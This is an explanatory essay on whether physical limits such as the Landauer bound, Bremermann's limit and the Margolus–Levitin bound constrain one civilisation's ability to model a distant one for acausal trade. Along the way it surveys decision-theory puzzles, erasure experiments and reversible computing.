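# Physical limits of computation and the simulation of other minds

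## What does it mean to ask whether physics limits the modelling of other minds?

Computation always happens in some physical thing, such as a brain or a silicon chip, so physics limits how much of it a given amount of energy, matter and time can support. Those limits matter to decision theory, the study of rational choice, because some decision theorists think that an agent can have reason to cooperate with others it will never meet or hear from, as long as it can work out what they would do. That takes computation, and it might take a great deal if the others have minds as complicated as human ones.

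Suppose two civilisations are so far apart that no signal from either will ever reach the other. One cares most about wilderness and the other about music, and each cares about these things wherever in the universe they occur. The first has already turned most of its territory into wild land, so it would gain little from protecting one more planet. The second has likewise built so many concert halls that it would gain little from more. If the first devoted a planet to music and the second left a planet wild, both would gain by their own values. But neither can propose this trade or check that the other has kept to it, and each would gain even more by keeping its own planet while the other gave one away.

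Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats situations like this as a bargaining problem among many civilisations in causally disconnected parts of a large universe. Each civilisation has to engage in acausal modelling, which means reasoning about an agent with which it can exchange no signal, in order to act well given what that agent would do. Treutlein separates two forms of cooperation. In acausal trade, each agent acts for the other's benefit because it predicts that the other does likewise, and Treutlein describes the agents as reaching agreement by simulating each other. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent doesn't simulate anyone, but treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding the same way. Mutual simulation seems to require a lot of computation and reliance on similarity almost none,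 so a physical limit could matter a lot for acausal trade and hardly at all for evidential cooperation.

### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Both ideas grew out of two older puzzles. The physicist William Newcomb invented the first, and Nozick (1969) brought it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The being has already predicted whether the chooser will take only the opaque box or both boxes. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted both.

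| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever choice the predictor predicted. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box collect $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

The second puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two separated players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes posing a one-round version, with small cash prizes, to twenty friends by letter. The figures are the prizes, in dollars, for the player choosing the row.

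| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a near-copy who thinks the same way, the two are very unlikely to choose differently, so the choice is effectively between 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting. Hofstadter stresses that this requires no mysterious connection between the players. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without either influencing the other.

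The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. On his analysis, Newcomb's problem requires only that the million dollars depend on some process that could be used to predict the choice, and that the choice have no effect on that process. The prediction need not come before the choice, and nobody needs to hold a belief about what the chooser will do. A fellow prisoner who thinks somewhat like the chooser can serve as the predictive process. So can a civilisation in an unreachable part of the universe, if it thinks in a similar way.

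Causal decision theorists reject the argument for taking one box and for cooperating, because they judge an act by what it causes, and neither act changes what is in the box or what the other player does. Evidential decision theorists accept the argument because one's own choice is good evidence about a choice made in the same way. Logical decision theorists accept it because the two choices are outputs of the same computation and so cannot differ.

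*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the fullest statement of the logical view. It compares the chooser and the predictor's model of the chooser to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but give the same answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares don't extend this to every correlation. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. They say that one should smoke, since the lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning, whereas the usual evidential theory recommends abstaining. For a logical decision theorist, then, a correlation with a distant agent matters only if that agent actually represents or shares the chooser's reasoning.

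None of this is settled. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, sides with those who take both boxes, because the chooser never gets to choose whether to have the million. The philosopher John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thinks Lewis failed to accept what his own argument showed. Leslie imagines a symmetrical universe in which every person has a mirror-image double. Throwing a stone doesn't cause the double to throw one, but it does make certain that he will, and Leslie counts that as equally good for getting things done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that causal decision theorists can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a habit of taking one box before the predictor makes its prediction. That concession won't help the two civilisations, because a habit in one can't cause a prediction in the other.

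If the causal decision theorists are right, a civilisation that modelled its distant counterpart perfectly would learn what the counterpart does but still have no reason to give up the planet. Whether it could build such a model depends on physics and logic, not on which decision theory is correct.

### Four ways of modelling an agent

Lewis thought that the clearest example of a predictive process was simulation, in which one puts a replica of the person in a replica of the predicament and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or it could be a pattern of bits in a computer or marks on paper, provided that the pattern corresponded to the person in the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise allow the predictor to use a mental picture of the agent, some notes or a computer simulation. These models would require vastly different amounts of physical resources.

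The most demanding kind of model is an exact physical copy. To copy a particular person, someone would have to measure a living brain in such detail that, Leslie suspects, the X-rays would destroy it. Even a gentler method would be limited by Heisenberg's principle, which says that the more exactly one knows a particle's position, the less exactly one can know its momentum. And no one can measure a civilisation beyond the reach of all signals. But copies might exist without anyone having made them. Treutlein considers it likely that a vast universe contains agents very similar to humans, and an agent with such a double models it by making its own decision.

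An emulation reproduces a mind by running its internal mechanism step by step, usually on different hardware. If the mechanism is a network of nerve cells, the emulation has to track the cells and their connections but can ignore most of what individual atoms do. The amount of computation required depends on how many steps the mechanism takes and how finely it must be modelled.

A coarse model predicts some of an agent's choices without representing the internal mechanism behind them. For example, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends, asking each to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Of the first seven replies he describes, five were for defecting and two for cooperating. He asks whether one could project from these to a split of about fourteen to six among all twenty, much as television networks call an election from a few early towns. This projection requires simple arithmetic and no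 knowledge of anyone's neurons, but it is little help in predicting individual choices. Hofstadter had expected his friend Dorothy Denning to cooperate and her husband Peter to defect, and each did the opposite.

The last way is to find an argument or a proof about what the agent will do. Hofstadter's case for cooperation has this form. He says that if reasoning alone dictates an answer, all ideally rational players will reach it, so either they all cooperate or they all defect, and each of them should prefer the world in which they all cooperate. He reached this conclusion without simulating anyone. But his friends' answers surprised him. An argument about an agent is only as reliable as its premises, and "ideally rational" was evidently a poor description of his friends. The premises can be much firmer for a computer program, since someone who has the program's text can sometimes prove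 what it will output without running it.

A limit on one of these methods need not limit the others. Finding 6,288 + 1,048 exactly requires carrying out the addition, but a rough estimate is enough to learn that the answer lies between 7,000 and 8,000, and the last digits are enough to prove that it is even. Someone with too little computing power for the full addition might still manage the estimate and the proof. Similarly, even if nobody could emulate a distant civilisation, somebody might still be able to predict the one choice that matters, which is whether to give up the planet. The limit on emulation would rule out an accurate enough prediction only if no shortcut could predict that kind of choice, or if cooperation required more accuracy than the shortcuts can give.

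### Physical, logical and informational limits

Modelling a distant agent faces different kinds of obstacles, and people who call it impossible may have any of them in mind.

Physical limits concern energy, speed and memory. In Scientific American's *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985), Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer asked how much energy a computation must use, how long it must take and how large the device must be. They wanted answers that rest on fundamental principles alone and hold for every possible machine, and they warned that the limits known at the time were very far from those of real technology. Bremermann's limit, an estimate of how fast a kilogram of matter can process information, is an answer of this type. Physical limits are matters of degree. A civilisation with a thousand times the energy can usually compute more, so the question is whether a computation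 needs more energy than exists.

Logical limits come from self-reference. The first civilisation wants to give up its planet only if the second will, and the second is working out whether the first will. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, complained of the same problem. If the others all do one thing, he should do another, but then they will anticipate that and do something else, and so on without end. A faster computer gets through more rounds of this reasoning but never reaches a last one. Agents might be able to avoid the obstacle by reasoning about each other without circularity, but extra energy doesn't help to find out whether they can.

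Informational limits come from not knowing whom to model. In Treutlein's model, each civilisation has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and the others can only assign probabilities to what that type might be. The wilderness-lovers could have a flawless emulator and still not know which mind to load into it. They could try many candidates, but each one takes computation, so knowing less about the other side means needing more energy and time. Even with unlimited energy, they would not learn which candidates exist or how common each one is.

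### Bits, operations, entropy and temperature

The physical limits are stated in bits and operations. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a memory of *n* bits can be in any of 2ⁿ distinguishable states. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as passing two bits through an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Estimates of computing power more often count FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. It takes many elementary operations, so figures in the two units can't be compared directly.

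Bennett and Landauer say that a process destroys information when it makes two previously distinct situations indistinguishable. Their example is a rubber ball dropped from a height of either one metre or two. If the ball lost no energy, anyone could tell its starting height from the height of its bounces. But friction brings it to rest, and then a ball dropped from two metres looks exactly like a ball dropped from one. The energy of the fall has gone into the random motion of molecules in the floor, the air and the ball, and any remaining trace of the starting height is spread among those molecules, where no one can read it.

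Entropy measures that kind of hidden detail. It counts the microscopic arrangements that a thing could be in, given what is known about it on the large scale. For *W* equally likely arrangements the entropy is

S = k ln W,

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by one metre.) A memory holding *n* bits of completely unknown content has 2ⁿ equally likely arrangements, and so its entropy is *n* k ln 2. Each unknown bit contributes k ln 2, which is why physicists can convert between quantities of information and quantities of entropy.

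When a small quantity of heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, measured in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), their entropy rises by Q/T. A warm room is at about 300 kelvins and empty space is at about 2.7, so the same heat adds roughly a hundred times as much entropy in empty space as in the room. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from small chance fluctuations. A machine that lowers the entropy of its memory must therefore raise the entropy of something else, which is why erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer bound.

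## How little energy can a computation use?

A memory can store one bit as the position of a tiny particle. The particle sits in one of two valleys with a hill between them, which physicists call a double well. The left valley stands for 0 and the right valley for 1. Surrounding molecules constantly knock the particle about, typically with an energy of only about kT. If the hill is much higher than that, the particle almost never crosses it, and the memory keeps its bit.

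Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the left valley by the same procedure, whichever valley it started in. A machine that first measured the particle's position would copy the bit somewhere else and then have to erase the copy.

Before the erasure the particle is equally likely to be in either valley, and afterwards only one valley is possible, so the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the bound from this loss. The surroundings must gain at least as much, so Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

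Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Landauer published this bound in 1961. The argument does not depend on what the particle or the valleys are made of, so it applies to any kind of memory.

A piston leads to the same figure. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, describe a cylinder that holds a single gas particle, with the bit given by which half the particle is in. Slowly pushing a piston down until only the lower half remains erases the bit. A one-particle gas in volume V has pressure kT/V, so halving the volume takes work

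W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

with the integral running from half the cylinder to the whole. At constant temperature the gas can't store this energy, so all of it leaves as heat.

The bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased in a room at 300 kelvins, and 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules in empty space at 2.7 kelvins. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures in the room and 4 × 10²² in space. Refrigerating a computer in the room doesn't reduce the total energy needed below the room-temperature bound, because the refrigerator still has to deliver the same k ln 2 of entropy to the room, which takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvins. Cooling lowers the bound only if the machine can release its heat directly into cold surroundings, which is why some authors have proposed waiting for a colder universe.

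Erasing a bit takes less energy if its value is partly known, because there is less entropy to remove. Resetting a bit that is certain to be 0 takes no energy. An AND gate that replaces two unknown bits with its output starts with two bits of entropy. The output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it holds 0.81 bits. The gate therefore loses about 1.19 bits of entropy and must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 as heat.

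### Tests with beads, magnets and circuits

Nobody tested the bound for half a century because the heat involved is far too small for any thermometer to measure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit the physicist Ken Sekimoto with a way around this. Researchers who know the forces on a particle can calculate the work and heat from its recorded path alone. The calculation excludes the energy used by the camera and lasers.

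Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012 and have also published a full account. They used a laser to hold a glass bead two micrometres across in water. The laser jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, so that each point acted as an energy valley, with a hill between them. At full laser power the hill was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have crossed it by chance about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit stored in the bead's position, they lowered the hill to about 2.2 kT, moved the whole water cell so that the drag of the water pushed the bead towards the chosen valley, and then raised the hill again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. Slower erasures produced less heat, and a fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.693 kT.

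In at least one run in twenty, the bead ended in the wrong valley. Erasure that sometimes fails can use less energy, and if it succeeds only 80% of the time, the minimum drops to 0.19 kT. Bérut and colleagues corrected for this by averaging over only the runs that had ended correctly.

Jun and colleagues removed most of that difficulty by replacing the physical valleys with calculated ones. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert at that spot, and electrodes applied it. The hill between the valleys could then be 13 kT high, enough to prevent accidental crossings. For very slow erasures, the work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They then ran almost the same procedure without the tilt that drives the particle to one side, so that it ended in either valley at random and the number of possible states stayed at two.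 The work in this control run approached 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. I think the control would persuade a sceptic more than the 0.71 kT figure, since the two procedures differ only in whether they halve the number of possible states.

The bound applies only to the average work. In single runs, the work often fell below the bound and was sometimes negative, because the random knocks happened to push the particle in the right direction.

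Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the bound on nanoscale magnets, which are much closer to a practical memory than the beads used in earlier experiments. They reset the magnets with applied fields and used the magnetisation's response to calculate the energy dissipated, which agreed with the bound to within two standard deviations. Experiments on circuits have also confirmed that operations which erase nothing can dissipate far less energy. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT dissipated only 0.01 kT.

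### Why faster erasure costs more

An erasure reaches the bound only if it takes unlimited time. In the bead experiment, this is because water resists the bead with a force proportional to its speed. Moving the bead a distance d in time τ therefore takes a force proportional to d/τ and produces heat proportional to d²/τ. Halving the time doubles this extra heat. With the constant that Bérut and colleagues fitted, an erasure produces about 0.9 kT of heat if it lasts 40 seconds and 1.5 kT if it lasts 10.

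Those times are long because a bead moves slowly in water. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that the constant is comparable to the time a particle needs to diffuse from one position to the other, so it depends on the device. They used a tiny cantilever, a springy beam that vibrates about 1,000 times a second in air, and their constant was about 4 milliseconds, roughly 2,000 times shorter than the bead's.

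At higher speeds the cantilever heats up, because it needs about two vibrations to exchange heat with the air. An erasure quicker than that doubles its temperature, much as a quick stroke of a bicycle pump heats the air inside. Halving the possible states then takes kT of work instead of kT ln 2, plus the work done against friction. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulated cantilever to find efficient ways of erasing quickly, then ran its solutions on the real one. For an erasure lasting a single vibration, the network's procedure needed a quarter of the work of the standard one. At speeds where the standard procedure stopped working, the network's procedure failed in fewer than about one run in a hundred. Nobody has proved that these procedures are the best possible.

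### Erasing below the bound

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using 0.54 kT, 22% less than the bound. They also used a cantilever, with a feedback circuit that swapped one valley for the other whenever the tip crossed the midpoint. They then delayed each swap until the tip was slightly past the midpoint. Each late swap took some energy out of the tip, so the tip moved as though the air around it were colder. With this lower effective temperature, Landauer's formula predicted the 0.54 kT they measured. Swapping early warmed the tip instead, and erasure then took about 0.9 kT.

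Running the circuit accounts for the missing heat. Near the midpoint, the tip's position no longer determines which valley is switched on, so the circuit has to store that information as a bit outside the cantilever. Dago and Bellon consider a very long delay. The tip would stay in its original valley until the very end and the measured work would be zero, but the circuit would then have to erase its record of the valley, which would take exactly kT ln 2 of energy.

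The feedback circuit is a version of Maxwell's demon. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a small door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One side gets hot and the other cold without any work, and an engine could run on the difference, contrary to the second law. Bennett answered that the demon has to remember what it saw. Its memory eventually fills up, and clearing it takes at least as much energy as the engine produced.

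### Norton's objection

Jun and colleagues say that such arguments have persuaded most physicists but that a few authors remain sceptical. One of them is the philosopher of science John Norton, who thinks the usual proofs assume what they set out to prove. The energy that erasure requires is supposed to explain why a demon can't break the second law, but the derivation from the double well used the second law to obtain that energy. Norton and John Earman put this as a dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, it fails by assumption, and talk of information adds nothing. If it might not obey the law, the claim that erasure requires this energy needs independent support.

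Norton's *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005) also disputes the step that assigns k ln 2 of entropy to an unknown bit. A particle trapped by a high hill is in one of two valleys and can't reach the other. He argues that not knowing which valley it is in doesn't give it the entropy of a particle that is free to move through both. Lowering the hill lets it move between them and creates entropy, but he sees no proof that every method of erasure must include such a step.

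The best reply comes from stochastic thermodynamics, which studies small systems by following their individual paths. It starts from an equation of motion in which the surroundings deliver random knocks of a strength fixed by their temperature. From this, Bérut and colleagues obtain a result about the work W in runs that end in the chosen valley. For a perfectly reliable erasure, the average of e^(−W/kT) over those runs is exactly ½. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so e^(−⟨W⟩/kT) ≤ ½, and therefore

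⟨W⟩ ≥ kT ln 2.

The ½ here is the share of time that a freely wandering bead would spend in the chosen valley, not a measure of anyone's ignorance. The experimenters knew where the bead started in every run, but this made no difference because they used the same procedure for both starting positions and ran it equally often from each.

That answers the complaint about entropy better than the one about circularity. The assumption about random knocks implies both the bound and that the second law holds on average, so anyone who doubts the assumption for a demon can doubt both conclusions. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) presents the bound as a rigorous consequence of statistical physics, and the bound is as secure as statistical physics. Norton may well be right that it can't serve as an independent defence of the second law, but a computer engineer who already accepts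 that law doesn't need one, and the measurements agree with the bound.

Stochastic thermodynamics also distinguishes releasing heat from wasting energy, though the bound is often stated as if they were the same. Someone who has slowly compressed the one-particle gas can slowly let the piston out again and get all the work back, although the original bit is lost. Condon and colleagues therefore measure waste by the increase in total entropy, and slowly erasing a truly random bit does not increase it.

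However, computers rarely hold truly random bits. Most of their bits follow from other bits still in memory. Condon and colleagues give the example of Eve, who sends copies of one random bit to Alice and Bob. Alice can't communicate with Bob, so she has to release kT ln 2 of heat when she erases her copy. But there is one unknown bit in total both before and after the erasure. The heat is wasted because it raises the entropy of the surroundings without a matching fall in the entropy of the bits. If Alice could have used Bob's copy to reset hers, she would not have had to release any heat.

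### Compute, copy, uncompute

Landauer expected most useful computation to consist of logically irreversible operations, so that a computation of *t* steps would dissipate about *t* × kT ln 2 of energy. In 1973 Bennett showed that these operations need not be irreversible, because a computer can clear each intermediate result by using the data that produced it.

The Toffoli gate is a suitable building block. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which remain unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the 0. Toffoli and NOT gates, with some spare bits, can carry out any logical computation, but they leave intermediate results in memory. A machine can use the following steps to find whether *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1 without leaving intermediate results behind.

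1. Compute. Starting with two blank scratch bits, one Toffoli gate writes "*a* AND *b*" on the first. Another combines this with *c* and writes the answer on the second.
2. Copy. The machine copies the answer onto a blank output bit. This is reversible, because the output bit was known to be 0.
3. Uncompute. The machine applies the two Toffoli gates again in the opposite order, and both scratch bits return to 0.

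Only the inputs and the answer remain, and the machine has erased nothing. The same method works for a program of any length, and if each step is slow enough, the total heat can be as close to zero as one likes.

The method takes about twice as many steps as the original program, and far more memory. Bennett's first version keeps a record of every step until the answer is ready, so a program that runs for a long time using little memory would need an enormous amount. He later reduced the memory needed by storing only occasional checkpoints, which are complete copies of the machine's state, and recomputing the steps between them. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) shows that a machine with S checkpoints can get through 2^(S−1) segments of a program and finish with a clean memory. Each extra checkpoint doubles the number of segments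 and, in Bennett's scheme, triples the number of moves. So 21 checkpoints are enough for about a million segments but take about 3.5 billion moves, more than 3,000 times as many as running the program directly. Nobody knows whether every program has a reversible version that increases both time and memory by no more than a constant factor.

All this recomputation uses energy if the machine has to finish in a reasonable time, because every step then produces some friction. Thumann and Soloveichik show that erasing some checkpoints can use less energy, even when there is enough memory to avoid erasure. If erasing a checkpoint takes less energy than one reversible move, the best policy is to erase every checkpoint as soon as it is no longer needed. As erasure takes more energy relative to a reversible move, the best policy is to compute reversibly in longer and longer blocks, with one erasure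 after each.

### What a reversible computer still has to erase

Uncomputing clears only what the machine computed. The input remains, and if the machine needs that space for a new input, it has to erase the old one. Sometimes it could recompute the input from the answer, but as Condon and colleagues point out, that may be impossible or hopelessly slow. It can be impossible because many inputs can share the same answer, and slow because some functions are easy to compute but seem to be very hard to invert.

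Errors are a more persistent problem. A machine might keep three copies of each bit and correct them by majority vote, so that 110, 101 and 011 all become 111. This is logically irreversible. The machine could record which copy was wrong, but that record would be random noise, so running the program backwards wouldn't remove it and the machine would eventually have to erase it. If each step goes wrong half a per cent of the time, noise adds about 0.05 bits of entropy per step, and removing that entropy releases at least 0.05 kT ln 2 of heat. The unavoidable heat from a reversible computer therefore depends on the number of errors and discarded inputs, not on the number of operations.

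Ordinary circuits erase their intermediate results, and Condon and colleagues calculate how much energy this wastes even with ideal gates. One of their examples is a circuit that checks whether *n* random bits are all 1 and then erases everything except the answer. The fast design combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Its waste grows in proportion to *n*. The slow design goes through the bits one at a time, and its waste stays below a fixed amount no matter how large *n* is. This is because its running result is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, and erasing a bit whose value is almost certain wastes almost no energy. These figures assume that engineers can tune each gate to the inputs it will receive and run it infinitely slowly. Finding the perfect tuning for a given circuit is computationally intractable in general.

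### How close hardware has come

Real chips use far more energy than the bound, though published estimates of the gap differ widely. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) puts the switching energy of CMOS, the standard technology of silicon chips, at about a million times the bound. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) says that modern computers use a billion times more energy than the bound. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) estimates that CMOS could get as low as about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per transistor switching. At least part of the disagreement must come from how much of the machine each figure includes.

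| | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the bound at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One transistor at the CMOS floor (Loss) | 10⁻¹⁷ | about 3,500 |
| Toffoli gate built from 16 such transistors (Loss) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 56,000 |
| CMOS switching (Thornton) | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about a million |
| Modern computers (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) | about 3 × 10⁻¹² | about a billion |

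Condon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. At the bound, that much energy would be enough to erase about 6 × 10³⁸ bits at room temperature.

Ordinary chips use so much energy because they throw away electric charge. To write a 1, a chip connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, and the sudden flow of charge turns ½CV² into heat. To write a 0, it dumps the stored charge to ground. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and later return the charge to the supply. If the rise takes time T through a resistance R, the loss is (RC/T)CV², so a slower rise wastes less. In practice, leakage from real transistors limits the savings because it adds up over a longer cycle.

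Thornton explains why such circuits benefit from reversible logic long before they get near the Landauer bound. Charge can return to the supply only along a path that the circuit's data keep open. If the circuit has erased those data, the path is gone and the charge's energy turns into heat. An erasure then dissipates about as much energy as an ordinary switching event, a million times kT ln 2.

Engineers have known this for decades. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a commercial-scale product. He blames the inductors that store the returned charge's energy between cycles, because they lose too much of it, and proposes superconducting ones. His own company works on the technology, so his optimism needs independent support. He estimates that a single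 superconducting layer would be enough for the chips that control quantum computers at 4 kelvins, but that a high-end AI processor would need hundreds.

Loss proposes a Toffoli gate, not yet built, that stores bits in the spins of single particles in a semiconductor. In his simulations, the gate at 4 kelvins uses about 125 kT ln 2 with the losses assumed for an existing device, and less than kT ln 2 with improvements he considers achievable. Refrigeration would multiply the energy use by several hundred, but he calculates that the gate would still use about a hundred times less energy than a room-temperature CMOS gate, and tens of thousands of times less with the improvements.

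### What the bound limits

With energy E and surroundings at temperature T, a civilisation can erase at most E/(kT ln 2) unknown bits. This also limits how many operations its computers can perform if they erase a bit at every operation, but not if they compute reversibly. In either case, the bound does not limit how fast a computer can run or how much it can store.

This matters a lot to the wilderness-lovers, who want to know only whether the music-lovers will leave a planet wild. Suppose they have a complete description of a music-lover's mind and a reversible computer. They can run the emulation until it decides, copy the one-bit decision, and then run the emulation backwards until its memory is blank again. They don't have to erase any intermediate states, however many steps the emulation took. They do need memory for checkpoints, time to run everything at least twice, and energy to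 correct errors and to run at a finite speed. To emulate a different candidate, they must find room for a second description or erase the first, unless they generated the first by a computation they can also undo.

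## How fast can matter compute, and how much can it store?

A reversible computer could run an emulation while releasing very little heat, but physics would still limit how fast it could compute and how much it could store. These limits depend on the energy the machine contains while it runs, which it can still have afterwards, whereas the Landauer bound concerns the energy it turns into heat.

### Bremermann's conjecture

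In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no computer or living thing can process data faster than some maximum rate. A machine has to represent information by some physical quantity, and he chose energy. Suppose a machine has energy E available for this and can distinguish two energies only if they differ by at least ΔE. A single component with E/ΔE energy levels would use the energy inefficiently, since a thousand levels store only about ten bits. The machine can store more with E/ΔE separate components, each holding either ΔE or nothing, because each component stores one bit, for a total of E/ΔE bits.

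To use a bit, some part of the machine has to read it, which Bremermann treated as measuring an energy. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt can't distinguish energies closer together than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The machine can then read at most EΔt/h bits in time Δt, or E/h bits per second. A machine of mass m has no more energy than mc², where c is the speed of light, so the maximum rate for one kilogram is

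mc²/h = (8.99 × 10¹⁶ J) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

Bremermann rounded the limit up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10⁹³ bits, but chess has something like 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. He concluded that faster computers alone would not solve problems that require searching through so many possibilities.

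Bremermann's argument is loose in several places. He used "processing" to mean sending bits from one part of a machine to another, which isn't the same as performing logical operations on them. He also did not prove that reading a signal always amounts to measuring an energy. A more serious problem is that he used the uncertainty principle to argue that a precise measurement of energy has to take a long time, an idea that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the principle instead limits how soon a system can change into a distinguishably different state. Landauer said of estimates like Bremermann's that anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin and persuade a lunch companion that it is a fundamental limit, but "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins" (quoted in Sandberg (1999), *The Physics of Information Processing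 Superobjects*). Bremermann called his result a conjecture because he knew he had not dealt with every complication.

### The fastest single chain of steps

Bremermann's figure is for the bits moving through all parts of a machine at once, so it doesn't show how quickly the machine can take steps that each need the previous result. The mathematician W. W. Bledsoe, who heard about Bremermann's conjecture in 1960, saw that this also depends on the speed of signals. Signals cross a smaller memory sooner, but at a given density a smaller memory has less mass, and by Bremermann's argument less mass means slower reading. Bledsoe balanced the two delays for the smallest conceivable machine, which has two bits. He found that no machine made of materials no denser than those on Earth could fetch a bit in less than about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

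*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) derives a limit that holds at any density. An object of mass M collapses into a black hole if it is smaller than about GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light, so a signal needs at least GM/c³ to cross a processor of that mass. For one kilogram, this is 2.5 × 10⁻³⁶ seconds, far longer than the minimum of 7 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds per bit from Bremermann's argument. A lighter processor has a shorter crossing time but a longer minimum time per bit, and the two are equal at about 5 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, where one step takes about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. A processor that works one step at a time therefore cannot exceed about 10⁴³ bits per second, whatever its mass.

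Gorelik's gravitational limit applies to the speed of a single chain of dependent steps. It does not lower Bremermann's limit on the total rate of computation, although Gorelik presents it as a replacement. A kilogram of matter can contain a huge number of processors working in parallel, and none of them has to finish a step in 7 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds.

### The Margolus–Levitin bound

A 1998 theorem by Margolus and Levitin gave limits of this kind a firmer basis. Their paper, *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, examines how quickly a physical system can pass from one distinguishable state to another. Two quantum states are fully distinguishable, or orthogonal, if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The 0 and 1 of an ordinary bit are orthogonal.

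A quantum system with an exactly definite energy never changes in any observable way. To change, it has to be in a superposition, which combines several energies at once. Let pₙ be the probability that a measurement would find the energy Eₙ, counting the lowest possible energy (the ground state) as zero. The average energy is then E = Σ pₙEₙ. Each part of the superposition behaves like the hand of a clock and turns through an angle Eₙt/ħ in time t, where ħ is h/2π. The overlap between the original state and the state at time t is

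S(t) = Σ pₙ [cos(Eₙt/ħ) − i sin(Eₙt/ħ)].

The overlap is 1 at the start and 0 when the new state is orthogonal to the original. For it to be 0, the cosines and the sines must each average to zero. The proof relies on an inequality that holds for every x ≥ 0:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the energies gives

Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π) Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ).

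Both sums vanish when the states are orthogonal. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so

t ≥ h/4E.

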